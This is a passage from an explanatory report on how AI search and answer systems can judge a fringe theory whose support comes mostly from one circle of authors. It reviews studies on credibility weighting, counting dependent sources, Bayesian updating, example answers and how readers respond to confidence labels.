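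It is also a good sign when people who don't care about the founder's theory use its results. Doctors could prescribe antibiotics for ulcers without meeting Marshall, and other geometers used Perelman's methods in their own work. IUT has a mixed record here. Mochizuki acknowledges that its supporters have not extracted a smaller new result about whole numbers that outsiders could check separately. Boyd thinks some of the papers' techniques may still prove useful in anabelian geometry, Mochizuki's original field, even if the proof fails.

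The founder of T could do all this without credentials, a famous journal or a large following. If the founder defined field depth through the rate of a clock, published a predicted value and posted the code for the calculation, a physicist with two good clocks could test T without first joining the circle. If the physicist reported that the prediction failed and the founder revised T in response, the system could cite that exchange, which would be a better source than another preprint.

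## Combining the signals in one system

Once a system has worked out where a theory's support comes from, it can remove documents from the search results, change their ranking, or keep them and add a note on their background for the model. Only the model can use an explanation such as "the founder edits this journal", because a ranking component needs a number.

### Three places to apply a weight

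Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared all three options in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, which became the CONFACT dataset. The correct answer was "no" for 486 of them.

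The researchers took ratings of each page's publisher from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Three small open models then answered the questions from the five highest-ranked paragraphs. The filtering method removed pages from publishers with low ratings. The weighting method ranked paragraphs by relevance + 0.8 × credibility. The third method put a description of the publisher beside each paragraph in the prompt.

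| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source information | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Filtering | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Weighting | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Background in the prompt | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

These are accuracy figures, and a system that always answered "no" would score 79.5%. The researchers therefore also reported macro-F1, which weights the "yes" and "no" questions equally. On that measure, background descriptions raised Llama's score from 66.1 to 68.0 and Mistral's from 70.8 to 73.1. The paper's text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama on these 611 claims, but the largest like-for-like gain for them in its results table is about 3 points.

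Ge and colleagues suggest that weighting did badly because the most credible page is not always the most relevant one, and because a single number loses most of what a description contains. Filtering can also remove a misleading page that the model needs to understand the dispute. All the gains were small, though, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The rating site is also unlikely to cover obscure publications, such as the journal that the founder of Theory T edits. The researchers had a language model write the missing descriptions, but this did not clearly improve the results.

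Weighting documents by reliability can work when the ratings are right. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's relevance by a reliability value for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. But the collection's metadata identified the unreliable sources, which a web search usually wouldn't do. The improvement was also measured in the ranking, not in the answers.

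Asking the model itself to rate the documents may add little. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model first assess each document's trustworthiness raised its score on a set of questions about common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19.

Earlier models often made poor use of credibility labels in a prompt. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training models on about 15,000 examples whose documents were labeled as having high, medium or low credibility. On questions where half or more of the retrieved news articles were fake, an ordinary Mistral model scored 0.204 without labels and 0.315 with them, while the trained version scored 0.613. But the labels in the training data were based on how well a document matched the question, not on who wrote it, so the founder's preprints would be labeled as highly credible sources on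 T.

### Credibility from agreement

Another approach is to estimate credibility from the documents alone, which needs no ratings. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, assume that credible documents tend to agree with one another. They turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then suppose that a perfectly true document exists somewhere in the same space, and score each real document by how close it is to that one:

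credibility of i = 1 ÷ D(i, truth)

D is the expected squared distance between two documents. Nobody can measure the distance to the true document directly. But if the documents' errors are independent, the distance between any two documents is the sum of their distances from the truth. For three documents i, j and k, this gives

D(i, truth) = ½ × [D(i, j) + D(i, k) − D(j, k)]

Suppose two of the founder's preprints are 2 units apart and each is 10 units from the physicist's critical post. Each preprint's distance from the truth is then ½ × (2 + 10 − 10) = 1, while the post's is ½ × (10 + 10 − 2) = 9. Each preprint gets a credibility of 1 and the post gets 1/9, only because the preprints resemble each other.

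The calculation goes wrong because the preprints' errors are not independent. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare. It is probably much more common when users search for a self-referential framework by name, because the circle wrote most of the pages that contain the name.

The method did help with ordinary questions, raising Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.7% to 64.3% on one set of 3,610 questions, although Gemma 7B's fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on another set. A system could also apply the method to groups of documents with a common origin instead of single documents. For T, this would leave only two groups, the circle and the physicist, but the formula needs at least three.

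### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines methods from the earlier sections. Researchers have tested only some of its parts, and not the procedure as a whole.

1. Decide from the user's question whether it is a name query or a topic query. For a topic query, leave the framework out unless independent sources on the subject discuss it.
2. Group the documents by origin, using authors, editors, employers, reference lists and shared mistakes.
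3. Count each group once as an endorsement, but read everything in it for separate arguments and experiments.
4. Look for outside assessments, searching in standard vocabulary as well as the framework's own.
5. Check the definitions, units, derivations and predictions directly.
6. Adjust the weight of the remaining evidence for its venue and citation pattern.
7. Discount weak sources, and filter them out only if using them is likely to cause harm.

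Grouping has to be a separate step because a model may identify two documents as related and still count both. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. For three medical claims, they asked which of two new papers came from a separate trial, and the model was right in all ten attempts for each claim. But when it weighed the evidence for the same claims, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts for each. With two further claims, an instruction to combine the evidence by trial cut this error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still counted the separate trials. These cases are few, but they suggest that identifying T's associates would not be enough to stop a system from counting their documents as independent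 support.

Showing a model one document from each group of copies can also help. Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream and showed four models one report from each group of detected copies. This lowered the models' acceptance rate for copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points. The average loss of true claims was at most 4.2 points.

A system should represent the founder's seven preprints with a summary of them all, not just the first. Shao and colleagues calculated the error from using only a source's earliest report and from using the majority position among its three reports. The majority position was more accurate unless the reports were completely dependent, when both methods were exact. It was also more accurate than counting every report separately at three of the four levels of dependence they examined, all except complete independence.

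Applying the discount separately to each group preserves the weight of outside sources. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes using the formula for the effective number of sources on each set of documents with the same author or origin. Suppose an independent laboratory publishes a paper supporting T, in addition to the circle's eleven documents. If the correlation is 0.9 within the circle and zero between the laboratory's paper and the circle's documents, the average correlation among all twelve is 0.75. Under a single discount, they count as 12 ÷ 9.25, or 1.3 sources, only 0.2 more than the circle alone. Separate discounts give 1.1 for the circle and 1 for the laboratory, or 2.1 in total. *Split the Labor* describes its formula as an untested approximation.

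Searching for outside assessments may also make the model less susceptible to repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models preferred one piece of evidence paraphrased several times to several distinct pieces, but were much more resistant to repetition when the documents openly contradicted each other. Training a model to ignore repetition, as Schuster and colleagues did, could add some protection.

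Direct checks can also depend on one another. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a small language model read the same document many times and estimated a correlation of 0.72 between its errors. At that correlation, ten checks of T's derivation by the same model would be worth only about 1.3 independent ones. A check by a different model, a proof checker or a short program would add more evidence.

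A system should consider venue and citations late because they often repeat what the grouping has already shown. The founder's journal and the 90% circle share are two more signs that T's documents depend on the founder. A system that grouped the documents and then halved their weight for each of these signs would penalise T three times for one fact. Venue and citations are more useful for judging a document from outside the group, such as a supposedly independent paper in a journal with no real peer review.

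When a user asks how to treat cancer, it is appropriate to filter out a page that recommends an untested treatment. If the user asks about that treatment by name, the answer should still describe it and explain the danger.

### Theory T before and after an independent test

For the query "What is Theory T?", the system groups the founder's preprints, the associates' papers and the web page together, and finds only one outside assessment, the physicist's post. Suppose that T's units and algebra are correct and that existing measurements are too imprecise to test its prediction that gravity is slightly weaker near a spinning body.

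The table applies the odds rule with the same prior odds as before, 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of 2 for the direct checks assumes that a true theory is twice as likely as a false one to pass them. The laboratory test has to check a prediction that differs from general relativity's. The laboratory has a 90% chance of reporting the predicted effect if T is true and a 1% chance of reporting it by mistake if T is false.

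| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of T afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The circle's eleven documents, counted once | 3 | 0.3% |
| The physicist's objection | 1/3 | 0.1% |
| Direct checks of units and algebra | 2 | 0.2% |
| An independent laboratory confirms the prediction | 90 | 15% |
| A second independent laboratory confirms it | 90 | 94% |

The first laboratory's result changes the probability far more than all eleven documents did. T would still probably be wrong, because the prior was so low, but physicists would have a good reason to repeat the experiment. If the first laboratory had looked for the effect and not found it, the probability would have fallen to about 0.02%.

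The confirmation is much weaker evidence if the laboratory depended on the founder. Suppose it analysed its data with the founder's software, which would show the effect 30% of the time even if T were false. The likelihood ratio would then be 3 instead of 90, and the probability would rise only to 0.6%.

### Model answers

Before any laboratory test, an answer to "What is Theory T?" could read:

> Theory T is a proposed theory of gravity whose founder claims that gravity is slightly weaker near a spinning body than general relativity predicts. All the published support found in this search comes from the founder and two associates, whose papers appeared in a journal the founder edits. A physicist outside the group has criticised the theory's equations. The search found no independent experiment, so the theory is untested rather than disproved. Physicists generally use general relativity,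 which has passed many precise tests.

The answer attributes the claim to the founder and explains where the support comes from, without calling the theory pseudoscience. It cites one or two of the seven preprints and links to the physicist's post.

An answer to "What causes gravity?" leaves T out, in line with due weight:

> According to general relativity, mass and energy curve space and time, and this curvature affects how objects move. We experience the effect as gravity. Physicists do not yet have a confirmed theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics.

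The first laboratory result would change the answer about T but not the answer about gravity, because a single unrepeated experiment doesn't belong in a short general explanation. It could be included in an answer about recent experiments that challenge general relativity.

The wording should match what outsiders have actually done:

| What the system found | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| No outside test | "The search found no independent test." |
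| An outside expert found an error, and the founder disagrees | "An expert has identified an error in this step. The founder disputes it." |
| One failed test | "One laboratory looked for the predicted effect and did not find it." |
| One successful test | "One independent laboratory has reported the effect. Nobody has repeated the experiment yet." |
| Several careful tests contradict the central prediction | "Experiments have refuted the theory's main prediction." |

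A model also needs the option to answer "unsure". When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that all the reports came from one source, it accepted almost no claims about invented people, true or false. When they also allowed "unsure" as an answer, it gave that answer for every false claim they tested.

### How readers respond to labels

Citations can make readers trust an answer even if the sources don't support it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated search answers on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Invalid reference links increased trust as much as valid ones. Four links to papers on T could therefore make T seem well supported even to readers who never opened them.

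Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each passage. The highlighting reduced trust even when some colours marked high confidence. A general warning colour might therefore make readers distrust the accurate description of T as well as T itself.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested written cautions as well as labels and percentages. They showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, mechanics or medicine. One caution was that not many sources gave the same instructions. Across formats, readers rated the accuracy of answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62 out of 5, and answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77. One sentence about T's lack of independent support may therefore have little effect on many readers.

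Labels may also distract readers from the argument itself. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared comments with and without labels saying whether a human or an AI wrote them. Without labels, readers were slightly less confident about fallacious comments (3.79) than sound ones (3.90). With labels, this drop was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups was not significant either.

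In a very small test by Ge and colleagues, four researchers judged claims with conflicting evidence. They were right 49.5% of the time without information about the publishers and 50.3% of the time with expert ratings. None of these experiments tested the effect of telling readers that all the support for a theory comes from one group. Developers would need to test such a statement before relying on it, and should check whether readers can afterwards explain the difference between "untested" and "refuted".

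### How the procedure can fail

A circle can hide its connections. Metales and colleagues found that text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited news reports to their originals, but none of the 600 versions reworded by three language models. A second test, which looked for new names in each report, caught most of the reworded articles but only 17% of naturally occurring articles that shared a source. If T's founder published under invented names and had a model rewrite each paper, a system could easily treat the papers as independent.

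Better text analysis can't fully solve this problem, as Bara proved with an example. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, support a claim that started at even odds. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if one report is a copy of the other, and an 84.5% chance if they are independent. The reports may contain the same text in either case, so a system that reads only the text must misjudge the probability by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. It needs other information, such as employment records or the original data, but people can falsify that too.

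A founder could also invent critics. A mild objection under a false name, followed by a long rebuttal, would make T appear to have survived outside scrutiny. Kawada and Kellis found that the stated origin of evidence affects how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms that origin. The words "an independent laboratory reports" could therefore give more weight to a document the founder wrote. A system should look for the laboratory's paper on its institution's own website and check that its authors have published before. It should group critics as it groups supporters, because an opponent could also invent several critics of a sound theory.

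For many obscure theories, the system will find no outside assessment. If direct checks don't settle the matter either, the probability it assigns will depend mostly on its prior, a guess about how often theories of this kind turn out to be right. The answer should then report what the search found without giving a precise probability. The system also needs to repeat the search from time to time, or it could keep calling T untested after a laboratory has tested it.

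Cost limits how often a system can run the full procedure. Weighing short reports is cheap. The 57,600 answers that Shao and colleagues collected from four commercial models cost $99.45, or about 0.2 cents each. Directly checking one derivation in each of the seven preprints would cost about $21, based on the $3 per problem that GPT-6 Astra cost on research calculations in physics. That is too much for a single free answer. A system could instead check a framework once, store the result with its date, and repeat the check when someone publishes a new version or an outside test. It could also run direct checks only when a name query returns documents that mostly share one origin.
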